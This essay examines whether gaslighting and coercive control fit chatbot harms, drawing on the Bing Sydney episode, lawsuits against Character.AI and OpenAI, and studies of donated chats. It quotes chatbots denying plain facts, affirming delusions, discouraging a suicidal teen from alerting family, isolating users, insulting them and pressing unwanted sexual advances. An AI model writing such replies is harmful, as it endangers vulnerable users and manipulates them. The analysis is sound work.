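# Gaslighting, coercive control and chatbots: do concepts of relational abuse fit the harms of companion and assistant AI?

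## What gaslighting and coercive control mean, and why they are applied to chatbots

Gaslighting and coercive control are forms of relational abuse, a pattern of conduct within a close relationship that harms or subordinates one party. Both terms originally described abuse in human marriages and partnerships. Users, campaigners and researchers now also apply them to chatbots, especially those that people treat as friends or lovers. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), an interview and diary study of sixteen young adults, describes a 21-year-old woman who told her romantic companion on Character.AI that she would be wearing a dress to a party. She said it answered, "No, don't put on this dress. It doesn't look good. Change your clothes." At other times it had told her that she looked like an idiot or that she was overreacting, and it threatened suicide when she wanted to break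 up.

The researchers classify this as possessiveness, aggression and coercion, and few people would dispute the label if a boyfriend had sent the messages. But a language model generated them, in the voice of a character that a user of the platform had based on a mentally ill figure from a book the woman did not know. She knew she was not dealing with a real person, yet the threat scared her enough to put her off trying another such relationship. Do concepts developed to describe abusive partners fit what happened to her, or did the exchange only resemble abuse, since there was no abuser?

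### Gaslighting

The word "gaslighting" comes from *Gas Light*, a thriller by the British playwright Patrick Hamilton that opened in London in December 1938. As Kirk-Giannini recounts in *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*, a husband named Jack secretly searches the apartment above his own for jewels. When he lights the lamps there, the gas flames in the couple's rooms dim. His wife Bella notices, and he tries to convince her that she cannot trust her perceptions. George Cukor's 1944 film, with Ingrid Bergman as the wife, changed the characters' names and made the story famous. According to Michigan Public's *Are you sure you know what 'gaslighting' is?* (2026), the husband in the film also moves objects around the house and tells his wife she is forgetful, and she works out the scheme only after a police inspector confirms what she saw.

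Neither the play nor the film contains the word "gaslighting". Michigan Public traces the verb to the anthropologist Anthony Wallace, who wrote in 1961 of a popular belief that one could "gaslight" a healthy person into psychosis by telling him that his behavior was a symptom. Early medical use stayed close to the plot. In a 1969 *Lancet* article, Barton and Whitehead described three cases in which someone tried to get an inconvenient person committed to a psychiatric hospital. In one, the manager of a retirement home gave a resident laxatives and then referred her for dementia and incontinence.

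Psychoanalysts described gaslighting less as a crime and more as a mutual process. In *Some Clinical Consequences of Introjection*, Calef and Weinshel (1981) connected it with introjection, a defense in which a person takes in something that belongs to somebody else. They held that victim and victimizer both take part, each for their own reasons. Robin Stern's self-help book *The Gaslight Effect* (2007), the most cited psychological work on the subject according to *Workplace gaslighting*, also treated gaslighting as two-sided. Stern compared it to a tango in which one partner exploits the other's fear that the relationship will fail.

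By 2022 the word "gaslighting" was so common that Merriam-Webster made it word of the year, and therapists were complaining that people used it for ordinary arguments. Stern now insists that gaslighting is a deliberate effort to undermine someone's reality. The sociologist Paige Sweet, whom Michigan Public also interviewed, thinks it is more often a defense mechanism for wielding power than an act of pure malice. *Defining Gaslighting in Gender-Based Violence* (Adair, 2025) reviewed 97 works and found no agreement on whether a gaslighter must intend the effect, so it defines gaslighting by observable behavior and its consequences. The works agree more on what gaslighting looks like. Seventy-four mention the distortion of reality or perception, and fifty list self-doubt or lost confidence among the results.

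As a working definition, gaslighting is conduct that leads a person to distrust their own perception, memory or judgment without good reason. It damages epistemic self-trust, which is a person's confidence in their ability to perceive, remember and judge. A man who falsely tells his wife he was at the office is lying, but he is gaslighting her only if he leads her to think she can't judge such things reliably. The phrase "without good reason" excludes cases such as a friend pointing out a real mistake, which may shake someone's confidence but helps them. The definition doesn't specify whether the conduct must be intentional, and the stricter conditions that philosophers have proposed differ most on this point.

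### Coercive control

The idea of coercive control draws partly on the study of prisoners. In 1957 the sociologist Albert Biderman described how torturers weaken and terrify prisoners of war, and *Bidermans Chart of Coercion Applied to Domestic Violence* credits Ann Jones, Susan Schechter and Evan Stark with applying his analysis to abuse in the home. Stark, an American sociologist and forensic social worker, came to the subject through a hospital study by his wife, Anne Flitcraft, according to Sandomir's *Evan Stark, 82, Dies; Broadened Understanding of Domestic Violence* (2024). Flitcraft, then a medical student, examined the injuries of 481 women who came to the emergency room at Yale New Haven in one month, and found physical abuse at ten times the rate the hospital had recorded. Talking with abused women and with traumatized veterans, Stark came to see the beatings as part of a wider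 strategy in which the men also made threats, kept the women from friends and family, and cut off their money, food and transportation.

The Domestic Abuse Intervention Project reached a similar picture from similar accounts. In 1984 its staff began work on a curriculum for violent men and held focus groups with women who had been battered. The Duluth Model's *Why was the Power and Control Wheel created?* describes the resulting diagram as a wheel with the words "power and control" at the hub, the tactics that women most commonly reported as the spokes, and physical and sexual violence as the rim that holds it together.

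Stark's purpose was partly legal. When women stood trial for attacking their batterers, their lawyers often appealed to battered woman's syndrome or post-traumatic stress disorder. Stark (1995), in *Re-Presenting Woman Battering*, thought these labels reductive and potentially demeaning, and wanted the defense to rest on what the man had done to the woman's liberty. In the 2007 book *Coercive Control*, Stark argued that the law counts assaults one at a time and so misses the pattern that traps the victim. Stark and Hester (2019), in *Coercive Control*, cite a study of policing in Northumberland, where a man was no more likely to face criminal sanctions after his fiftieth offense than after his first, because officers treated each complaint as new. Many of the acts in this pattern seem petty on their own. Stark's 2007 book describes the "micro-regulation of everyday behaviors", and its first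 example is how women dress. England and Wales made coercive or controlling behavior a crime in 2015.

Coercive control is a continuing pattern of demands, threats, monitoring, isolation and degradation that takes away a partner's freedom. A single order to change a dress is rude, but the same order every week, backed by threats and phone checks, leaves a person able to do less and less without permission. Stark's own wording, as quoted by the Florida Department of Children and Families, is stronger: "a malevolent course of conduct that subordinates women to an alien will". The Duluth Model likewise defines battering as something a man does intentionally. Both definitions assume that the abuser has a mind, which makes them awkward to apply to chatbots.

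### How the two differ

Gaslighting undermines a person's trust in their own mind, while coercive control restricts their freedom. Either can occur alone. A woman whose husband holds the bank card, reads her messages and sets a curfew may understand exactly what he is doing to her. Colleagues who brush off a woman's report of sexual harassment may make her doubt her judgment without controlling any part of her daily life. Kirk-Giannini counts that as gaslighting even though the colleagues are dismissive, not manipulative.

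Abusers often combine gaslighting with coercive control. Stark and Hester list "gas-light games" among the control tactics that women report in international surveys, and 25 of the works in Adair's review name isolation as a gaslighting method. In *Communicative Gaslighting*, McDonald (2024) explains that the combination works because a victim who loses confidence that she can interpret the world by herself comes to depend on the person who interprets it for her. Such dependence keeps people in a relationship without physical confinement.

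Neither term is a psychiatric diagnosis. Gaslighting does not appear in the *DSM-5*, the standard American manual of mental disorders, and the American Psychological Association regards it as a colloquialism, as theSkimm points out. Coercive control describes something one person does to another, and Stark promoted it as an alternative to diagnosing the victim. There is therefore no clinical checklist for judging whether a chatbot's behavior qualifies. The judgment depends on what the concepts are for and which of their parts are essential.

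### Companions, assistants, personas and memory

People use this vocabulary partly because some chatbots are sold as partners. A companion chatbot is one that a company builds or sells for a continuing social, emotional or romantic relationship. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) names Replika, Chai, Nomi and Character.AI as examples and lists the usual features: expressions of affection, a stable personality, recall of personal details, and in some products sexual role-play or unprompted messages. An assistant chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini is a general-purpose product, but some users form relationships with assistants too. Six of the sixteen people Chen and Hiniker interviewed had their relationship with an assistant. One of these romances began when the chatbot finished an essay with thanks to "my human partner" and the woman asked what it meant.

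A chatbot's persona is the character it plays. It is largely created by text describing a name, a history, a temperament and a way of talking, which the software places before the conversation so that the model continues in that voice. The company, another user or the person chatting may write this text. Who wrote it matters a good deal in working out where a cruel message came from. In the case of the dress, somebody had chosen a troubled character before the woman typed anything, so the possessive lines may have faithfully followed a description she had never seen.

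The app also adds memory. A language model does not by itself carry anything over from one conversation to the next, so the app stores earlier messages, or notes about the user, and feeds some of them back to the model with each new message. One participant told Chen and Hiniker that her companion would suddenly mention a small detail from days before, and that this made her feel he genuinely cared. Stored details also let a chatbot's conduct build on earlier conversations over weeks, and both gaslighting and coercive control usually describe conduct that lasts that long.

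Fraser and colleagues stress that people typically know the system is not a person but respond to it emotionally anyway, because conversational language sets off social reactions more or less automatically. Researchers also use the vocabulary of abuse to classify chatbot replies. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports an experiment in which a language model, posing as a user, chatted with companion apps for four exchanges and then said goodbye. Coders sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, including "physical or coercive restraint", meaning language that suggested the user was unable to leave. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for companions, the judge checks whether a reply amounts to gaslighting. In one test dialogue, DeepSeek-V3.2 passed because it encouraged a user to trust her accurate memory when someone else was manipulating her.

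### How training shapes what a chatbot writes

A language model starts out as a program that predicts text. Developers have it predict each next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in an enormous quantity of writing, and after each batch of predictions they adjust the model's internal numbers to make the words that actually came next more probable. The writing includes novels, scripts and forum posts, which contain many jealous husbands and pleading lovers. A program that has learned to predict how such people talk can also write the way they do when a persona or a conversation calls for it.

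Developers then adjust the model using human raters, who compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second program to score replies as the raters would, then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring replies more often. Much of a chatbot's politeness and helpfulness comes from this step. Because raters often prefer replies that agree with them, it also contributes to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interests.

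Product measures can have the same effect. A company may show one version of a chatbot to half its users and another to the rest, then keep whichever brings longer sessions, more return visits or more subscriptions. It can also use these figures as scores in further training. Both are forms of optimization, which means adjusting a system, by training or product testing, so that outputs that score well on some measure become more frequent. Suppose a user types "goodnight". One version replies "Sleep well", and another replies "Already? I was about to tell you something." If the second reply keeps more people typing and the company selects for that, it will keep the second version, even if nobody there wanted a clingy chatbot. The measure does not distinguish users who stay because they are enjoying themselves from those who stay out of guilt.

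Outsiders cannot easily judge how far this explains any particular reply. Chen and Hiniker interpret their findings as signs of design that retains users for profit, and the companies do profit when users invest in the relationship. But interviews and screenshots show only what a chatbot wrote, not whether the training text, the persona, the ratings or a product test led it to write that. The study also cannot show how common such replies are. It had sixteen volunteers, and the researchers approached some of them because they had posted publicly about their relationships.

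### Neighboring questions and the three views

People also use technology to abuse other people, which is a separate problem. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) summarizes research on abusers who use phones and location services to stalk people, and *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) tests whether AI agents will help a user with tactics such as isolation and surveillance. The existing terms apply easily to these cases because the abuser is a person. Users can also mistreat chatbots. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports "clear signs of gaslighting" directed at an AI agent, though it is unclear whether that case has a victim. In the example of the woman and the dress, a person was certainly on the receiving end, and the open question is whether there was an abuser.

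One view is that the terms apply to chatbots literally, because conduct with the form and effects of abuse is abuse whether or not the chatbot has a mind. Critics reply that this usage distorts what happens by attributing motives to a text generator, and that it draws attention away from the real sources of harm. Others apply the terms to the company that builds, tunes and sells the chatbot. Fraser and colleagues lean towards this view when they warn that providers who control intimacy at scale gain the means of "control through intimacy".

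## The recorded harms to users

Most of what the public knows about harmful chatbot conversations comes from screenshots, published transcripts and lawsuits, which vary in how much they prove. A full transcript shows both what the user typed and what the chatbot replied. In a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, the plaintiff's lawyers choose which passages to quote. When deciding whether to dismiss a complaint, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether the law would then offer a remedy, so a refusal to dismiss does not establish that the claims are true. A settlement ends the case before a judge or jury decides what happened.

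In the best-known cases, chatbots contradicted users about plain facts, agreed with their delusions, drew them away from other people or insulted them. In some conversations, they did several of these things.

### Denying plain facts

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine, code-named Sydney, to a limited group of testers. Within days one tester asked where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The film had come out two months earlier, but the chatbot replied that it was not out yet. It correctly gave the date as February 12, 2023, but maintained that this was before December 2022. When the user objected, it claimed instead that the year was 2022. The user then said their phone showed 2023, and the chatbot suggested that something was wrong with the phone. It went on to call the user "wrong, confused, and rude" and asked for an apology.

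Jon Uleis, who spread the screenshots on Twitter, wrote that the chatbot "gaslights" the user about the year, so people were applying the word to this kind of system almost as soon as it appeared. The user kept arguing, and nothing in the screenshots suggests that they began to doubt the date. Most people who shared the exchange found it funny.

A second conversation from the same week affected the user more. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, talked with the chatbot for about two hours on Valentine's Day and published the whole transcript. The chatbot declared its love for Roose. When he replied that he was happily married, it wrote, "Actually, you're not happily married," and added that he and his wife had just had a boring dinner. Roose had pushed it by asking about its hidden, darker self, as readers can see in the transcript. He knew he was talking to a program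 but still reported trouble sleeping afterwards.

After the first week, Microsoft attributed the trouble to two causes: sessions of fifteen or more questions could confuse the model, and the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. It soon limited testers to five exchanges per session. Nobody sued, and there was little lasting harm.

Chatbots have also made false statements about what the user is talking to. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that one of the state's charges is that the company did not disclose that its chatbots could claim to be real when talking to children. The complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), quotes the company as promising in its marketing that "Characters are good at pretending to be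 real". The footnote cites a help page for users who suspected that a real person was writing the replies, where the sentence has a different meaning and reassures them that this was not happening. The quotation still supports Kentucky's point, because the company did know that its characters fooled people.

### Affirming false beliefs

Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old woman from Alabama, died by suicide in June 2025. Dupré (2026) recounts in *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide of Woman ...* that she started using ChatGPT in December 2024 for help with emails and expenses, then grew more attached to it. Her family sued OpenAI in California in June 2026. They allege that the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, encouraged her suicide by feeding her grandiose religious delusions.

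The headlines quoted the reply "You are not delusional... you are prophetic". The ellipsis is in the published quotation, so readers of the headline alone cannot tell what came between the two halves or what Madison had written just before. The missing context matters less here than it might elsewhere, because it is hard to think of a context in which this would have been a good reply to a person losing touch with reality. OpenAI did not answer Dupré's request for comment, and the family's account remains an allegation.

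Michael Lines's case is unusually informative because he survived his suicide attempt. He is a Californian with bipolar disorder, which can cause periods of mania. During mania, people may sleep little, feel exceptionally powerful and sometimes hold delusional beliefs. His lawyers state in Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* that he had told ChatGPT about the diagnosis. During a manic episode in 2025, he came to believe that he was Jesus, then that ChatGPT was God, and finally that he should end his life to join it. On the day he attempted suicide, according to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), GPT-4o wrote, "This is your moment to step out, to detach, and to let go".

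Lines needed six months before he was ready to read the logs. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) reports that at one point he had told the chatbot he was worried about being delusional, and that it had carried on regardless. By affirming the delusion, the chatbot also contradicted an accurate judgment that he could still make about his own mind. His case resembles the quarrel over the year 2022 in that respect, but the stakes were much higher, and he had far less to check his judgment against than a person who could look at the date on a phone. He also alleges that when he logged in again, days after waking up in the hospital, the chatbot tried to draw him back in.

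Lines sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco state court at the start of July 2026. OpenAI responded that its models encourage users to seek real-world help, according to Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026). That may well be true of most conversations without being true of these. The chat logs are better evidence than anyone's memory of a manic episode would be, but the public has so far seen them only through the complaint and press reports, and no court has tested them.

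### Drawing users away from other people

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI persona based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she alleged that he had withdrawn from his offline life as he fell in love with the character. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarizes her central claim, that the chatbot's relationship with her son was emotionally and sexually exploitative and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

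The chatbot's messages to Setzer are hard to classify. When he wrote openly about suicide, it told him not to talk like that. "I won't let you hurt yourself, or leave me," it wrote, and added that it would die if it lost him. A crisis counselor would approve of the refusal to let him hurt himself but be alarmed by the refusal to let him leave. In their last exchange, he wrote of coming home to the character, and it urged him to come. Neither message mentioned death. He seems to have meant death by "home," and on that reading the reply encouraged his suicide, but a program continuing a love scene could produce the same reply to a user who was only on his way home.

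When Garcia sued, Character.AI offered its condolences and announced new safety features. In court it argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. The judge rejected that argument at an early stage of the case and let most of the claims proceed (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Character.AI and Google settled before trial, in January 2026 (Horwitz, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, 2026). At about the same time, they agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Google says it played no part in developing Character.AI's products.

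Adam Raine, 16, first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about his state of mind, although OpenAI had not built it as a companion. He died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI over his death, the first such suit against the company. They allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated him from the people who loved him.

The Raine complaint quotes some of the chatbot messages most relevant to relational abuse in any of these cases. When Adam wrote about being close to his brother, ChatGPT answered that the brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". It claimed that it had seen everything and was still there, and still his friend. Later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where his family might find it and stop him. The chatbot urged him not to, and proposed making their conversation "the first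 place where someone actually sees you". If the quotations are complete, the second reply steered him away from the people best placed to save his life.

Soon after the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken over long ones. Microsoft had given a similar explanation for Sydney's behavior two and a half years earlier. In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing Raine's death, arguing that he had misused ChatGPT and that it had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times. The Raines' quotations and OpenAI's count can both be accurate. Over months of conversation, a chatbot can give a user a crisis line one evening and disparage his brother on another, so the dispute is partly about which had more effect on Raine.

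### Degrading users

Kentucky filed its complaint against Character.AI and its two founders on January 8, 2026, with many specific allegations blacked out. The attorney general, Russell Coleman, filed the full text on October 7. It describes a chatbot that called a user unhappy with their appearance "ugly as hell" and "a whale", then recommended starvation to lose weight. It also describes another chatbot that encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. In March 2025, a user emailed the company's help center to report that a chatbot had turned aggressive, written "you are just a kid who have mental illness, good luck getting help", and told them to end their life.

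Read without context, these are the cruelest words in any of the cases, but they are also the ones we know least about. Horwitz points out that it is unclear how the chats came about. The filing alleges that at least some of the users were children but does not give everyone's age. The reported excerpts also don't make clear who wrote the personas or what the users asked for. These details matter because an insult from a character written as a bully, for a user who chose a bully, differs from the same insult from a character that had been kind for a month.

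The help-center email is stronger evidence in one respect, because the user complained to the company at the time, months before any state had sued, and someone who had wanted an abusive character would have had little reason to complain. The email also shows that the company had received a report of the problem.

Character.AI did not immediately respond to Horwitz's questions, though it has said before that it prioritizes its users' safety. In late November 2025, it had already stopped offering open-ended chat to users who give their age as under 18. Kentucky objects that a child can get around this with a false birth date. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behavior in October 2026 and could not. That is mildly reassuring about the current product, but one reporter's short test could easily miss behavior that is rare or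 appears only after weeks of use.

### How the cases stand in December 2026

No court appears to have found a company liable in any of these cases as of early December 2026. Garcia's suit ended in a settlement. The Lines and Madison suits are less than six months old, and Kentucky's claims have not gone to trial.

Character.AI may not exist in its present form long enough to defend itself. On October 12, 2026, five days after Kentucky filed its full complaint, the company entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a firm keep operating while a court supervises its debts or its sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs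 Acquisition won the auction for the app with an offer of $24.7 million in cash, or over $32 million counting other consideration. Disney is to pay $20 million for a license to some of the technology. Neither deal is final, and a Delaware judge will hear arguments about them on December 7 and 8.

Chapter 11 normally freezes private lawsuits against a company, but states can usually continue suits to enforce consumer protection law. Kentucky is seeking an injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits. A company losing money at this rate may have no profits to hand over, but the two founders are also defendants.

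The sale also affects the evidence. The buyer would receive users' chat histories along with the app, and 42 state attorneys general have objected, arguing that the original privacy promises should bind whoever owns those conversations. The company answered in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it is selling a working platform, not a collection of data, and that the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18. The attorneys general have good reason to care about privacy, but the same records would also show how often the company's chatbots wrote the kind of messages Kentucky quotes.

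### How common such harm is

Lawsuits cannot establish how common these harms are. People sue only after something has gone terribly wrong, and lawyers take the cases with the worst messages. Dupré counts more than two dozen suits in which people allege that long conversations with ChatGPT led to psychological harm, financial damage or death. Dividing that number by ChatGPT's users would give a tiny fraction that doesn't measure the rate of harm, because most people who are harmed never see a lawyer.

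Lawsuits are also weak evidence of causes. Mania can produce grandiose religious beliefs in people who have never used a chatbot. Lines claims that ChatGPT turned a manic episode into a weeks-long delusion, not that it made him bipolar. This is plausible, given how it responded to his doubts, but establishing it would require knowing how the episode would have gone without ChatGPT, which chat logs can't show. Setzer and Raine may each have had other troubles that plaintiffs have no reason to dwell on in a complaint. Logs can show a possible mechanism. If they are authentic and reasonably complete, they show that a product on general sale produced these replies to this person, who then built on them in the next message.

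To estimate how often harms occur, researchers need conversations that weren't selected because they ended badly. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest so far, using chat histories that users donated. An earlier study had surveyed 303 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, and 167 of them agreed to share their data. The team excluded 37 people who had sent only screenshots, then 41 transcripts that were purely role-played stories, which left 114 conversations from 110 people.

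Between three and five coders read each conversation message by message and kept the labels that a majority of them accepted. Their taxonomy lists 14 behaviors that may point to emotional overreliance, which the team defines as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive or that reduces a person's autonomy. Examples are letting the chatbot decide whether one's feelings are justified, or telling it that nobody else is needed. The taxonomy also lists 35 kinds of relational harm, from sadness to divorce. Coders could apply a harm label only if the harm had a meaningful link to the chatbot, so they did not count a user who was already miserable about a job and merely mentioned it.

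At least one reliance behavior appeared in 63.2 percent of the conversations, but the threshold was low. By far the most common behavior was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, for instance by asking about its experiences. This occurred in 58 of the 72 conversations that had any reliance behavior. Sharing details of one's private life was the second most common. Many people would do both on their first evening with a companion app, and Nguyen and colleagues stress that neither is harmful in itself. A few people relied on their chatbots very heavily, while most did so occasionally. Only about one user message in ten contained any of the behaviors, and five conversations accounted for 61 percent of those messages.

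Observable harm appeared in 12 conversations, or 10.5 percent. Negative emotions and dependency made up nearly half of the 117 recorded instances. The harms closest to gaslighting and coercive control were rare. The coders found undermined self-trust in two conversations, loss of autonomy in two, and the chatbot displacing other relationships in one. Thirteen of the 35 kinds of harm did not appear.

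The taxonomy records what happened to the user, so a harm in this count doesn't imply that the chatbot did anything abusive. One participant told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it asked him for his name. He was devastated, but the reply looks more like a memory failure than cruelty. Another user became more distressed when her chatbot suggested a therapist, because she couldn't afford one. Safety advocates generally want chatbots to make that suggestion. A third felt guilty for not spending enough time with her companion, and had also told it that it had helped keep her alive.

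One of the twelve does resemble what users complain of elsewhere. A woman wanted help with her relationship, and her chatbot repeatedly told her that the problem was her own emotional patterns. She told it that she felt blamed, and that she was not naive and did not need rescuing. She kept her own view of the situation but continued to confide in the chatbot and ask for its advice.

The 10.5 percent figure could be too high or too low for companion users in general. It rests on only twelve cases among 114 conversations, so even if the sample had been random, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 6 and 18 percent. The sample was not random, because users chose to donate their chats. Those who did may be more attached to their chatbots than most, or more comfortable with what the chats contain, and someone who died or felt humiliated is unlikely to have donated. Transcripts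 also omit any harm that a user never mentioned to the chatbot.

Of the 63 donors whose files had usable timestamps, half had histories that spanned less than about two and a half hours. Those histories were too short to show isolation or control, even if the users later experienced them.

The sample also doesn't represent most of the people in the lawsuits. The study covered only adults who used Replika or Character.AI, but Setzer and Raine were minors, and Raine, Lines and Madison used ChatGPT. Removing role-played stories made sense for a study of users' real feelings, but it may also have removed possessive lovers and bullies, who are stock characters in role-play. The newest conversations date from August 2025, so they provide little evidence about the models people use now.

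The companies could produce a much better count, because they hold the full conversation histories. Nguyen and colleagues found that freely available language models could recognize 12 of the 14 reliance behaviors reasonably well. But one in five messages in their test sets was a real example, and the detectors would raise many more false alarms in ordinary conversations, where most of the behaviors are far rarer. The detectors also looked for what users did, so somebody would have to build and check similar ones for what chatbots write. Running them over millions of private conversations would itself be a form of surveillance, as the team acknowledges. Without such a count, the evidence supports only the conclusion that chatbots have written things to users that would be abusive coming from a person, and that some of those users came to serious harm. Nobody outside the companies knows how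 often either happens.

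## The view that abusive conduct is abuse even without an abuser's mind

Some researchers would drop the qualification "coming from a person". If a chatbot insults a user every night, belittles the user's brother and pleads when the user tries to log off, they would call that abuse whether or not the software wants anything. On this view, the abuser's state of mind affects blame but not whether abuse took place.

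### Conduct and effect

People who support abuse victims often already respond to the conduct without establishing the motive. Suppose a woman tells a helpline that her partner reads her messages and sulks for days whenever she sees friends. The adviser can help her make a safety plan without finding out why he does it. He may enjoy dominating her, be terrified that she'll leave, or sincerely think that he is the injured party, but his conduct restricts her life in much the same way.

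Some official definitions also focus on results. The definition of violence against women in the Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty, covers gender-based acts that "result in, or are likely to result in" harm or suffering. McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026) adopt this definition in *Invisible No More*. They describe sexual harassment by a chatbot as unwanted sexual conduct that has the effect of violating a user's dignity or creating a hostile environment. One Replika user they quote complained that the app kept making sexual advances after repeated refusals. Establishing that the messages were sexual, unwanted and repeated doesn't require a theory of machine minds. Some philosophers' accounts of gaslighting also don't require intention.

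The helpline example supports this view less than it seems to. The adviser can skip the question of motive because a human partner can be assumed to have some motive, and knowing which one would rarely change the advice. But a man with dementia might accuse his wife every day of stealing from him, until she starts to doubt her own memory. A good social worker would take the effect on her seriously and get her help, but might well hesitate to call him an abuser. Effects are enough to justify helping someone, but whether they are enough to call the conduct "abuse" depends on what else people need the word for.

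### Having a name for it

People need a way to understand what has happened to them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker made the best-known case for this in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, using the story of Carmita Wood. In the 1970s, Wood worked in an office at Cornell University where an eminent professor repeatedly touched her and once forced kisses on her in an elevator. She became ill from the stress, quit and applied for unemployment benefits. When asked why she had left, she had no term for what had happened and gave personal reasons, and the state rejected her claim. She then met other women at Cornell with similar experiences. They considered several labels, including "sexual coercion", before settling on "sexual harassment", which seemed to cover both blatant and subtle forms of persistent behavior.

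Fricker calls the wrong done to Wood hermeneutical injustice. It occurs when a gap in a society's shared concepts keeps someone from making sense of an important part of their life, or from getting others to see it, and the gap exists because people like them have had little say in shaping those concepts. A patient whose disease medicine has not yet identified also lacks a word for their experience, but they are unlucky rather than wronged in this way. Fricker also describes testimonial injustice, in which prejudice makes listeners believe a speaker less than they should. A name can help with that too, since people find it easier to believe a complaint they recognize.

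Chatbot users could benefit in both ways. Someone who says that an app made them feel guilty for going to bed risks being laughed at, and may partly agree that the complaint is silly. McGlynn and colleagues point out that many of those affected may not recognize what happened to them as abuse. They found a similar problem among researchers. Of the 2,345 potentially relevant studies their search found, they judged that only 16 dealt with chatbots and violence against women and girls. Twelve of these were academic works, and only one of the twelve explicitly described its subject as violence against women. They call this "epistemic invisibility", meaning that researchers using existing frameworks do not recognize the harm as a harm.

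One of their examples is a paper by Knox and colleagues, who compared some chatbot behavior to toxic relationships and described it as showing high attachment anxiety. McGlynn and colleagues reclassify the same behavior as indicative of domestic abuse. Their review can't show that this label is better, because they treat any other description as a failure to see the problem. But the comparison helps their case in one respect, because "attachment anxiety" is a psychological description of something that may have no psychology. Researchers who avoid the word "abuse" can still be treating software as a person.

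Some of the silence is probably due to delay rather than hermeneutical injustice in Fricker's sense, since chatbots that can hold a convincing conversation for months are new. Companies' terms of service fit her concept better, because companies often use them to treat abusive output as the user's misuse of the product, and users have no part in writing them. Even so, Fricker's argument shows only that users need a good name for what happened, not whether it should be a term already used for the conduct of violent husbands.

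### Abuse that the chatbot starts

McGlynn is a law professor at Durham University, and most of her co-authors on *Invisible No More* are at Swansea University. Over five months, ending in March 2026, they reviewed the literature, interviewed 15 experts from women's organizations, the technology sector, and law and regulation, held a workshop, and read chatbot companies' published policies. They did not interview victims, because they had too little time to do it safely, and relied instead on published testimony and on organizations that work with survivors. *Invisible No More* describes the kinds of harm and gives examples of each, but does not estimate how often they occur.

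The map sorts cases by what the chatbot contributes. The chatbot may help a user stalk someone, act out a rape scene that the user began, or agree with a user's contempt for women. The most relevant category here is "chatbot-driven" abuse, in which the chatbot starts the abuse without particular prompting. McGlynn and colleagues' main examples are sexual harassment, coercive or grooming behavior, and sexual images made without the consent of the person shown.

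The image example is the least convincing. A journalist asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for a picture of Taylor Swift celebrating at a music festival, and it produced nudes. The journalist had not asked for nudity, but she had selected a mode called "spicy". Any wrong this did to Swift was not relational abuse, because she had no relationship with Grok.

As examples of coercion, they cite a legal complaint that Replika sends intimate messages early on to get users hooked. They compare this to "love-bombing", in which an abuser uses overwhelming affection to create dependence. They also cite ChatGPT's messages to Adam Raine about his brother, and the guilt-inducing replies that companion apps gave to users who said goodbye. They observe that abused women, too, are in most danger when they try to leave. That parallel is strained, because a study only of farewells can't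 show that manipulation is worse then than at other times.

Sexual harassment is McGlynn and colleagues' strongest example. Most users of companion apps are men, so the typical case is a female character pressing a male user for sex, the reverse of the usual pattern. They still consider this gendered, because the character plays out a stereotype of women as endlessly attentive and sexually available. This is a plausible criticism of the design, but it reveals little about what the man experienced.

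Companies commonly answer that such cases are user misuse. Character.AI's terms, for instance, make the user solely responsible. In Live Science's *AI chatbots are turbocharging violence against women and girls*, coauthor Yvonne McDermott Rees replies that the abuse results from how companies build, govern and optimize chatbots. Some chatbots keep pushing users, including children, into sexual exchanges they don't want, and a human who did that would be guilty of grooming or harassment. Durham University is more cautious in its summary, describing the harms as "not simply the result of user misuse".

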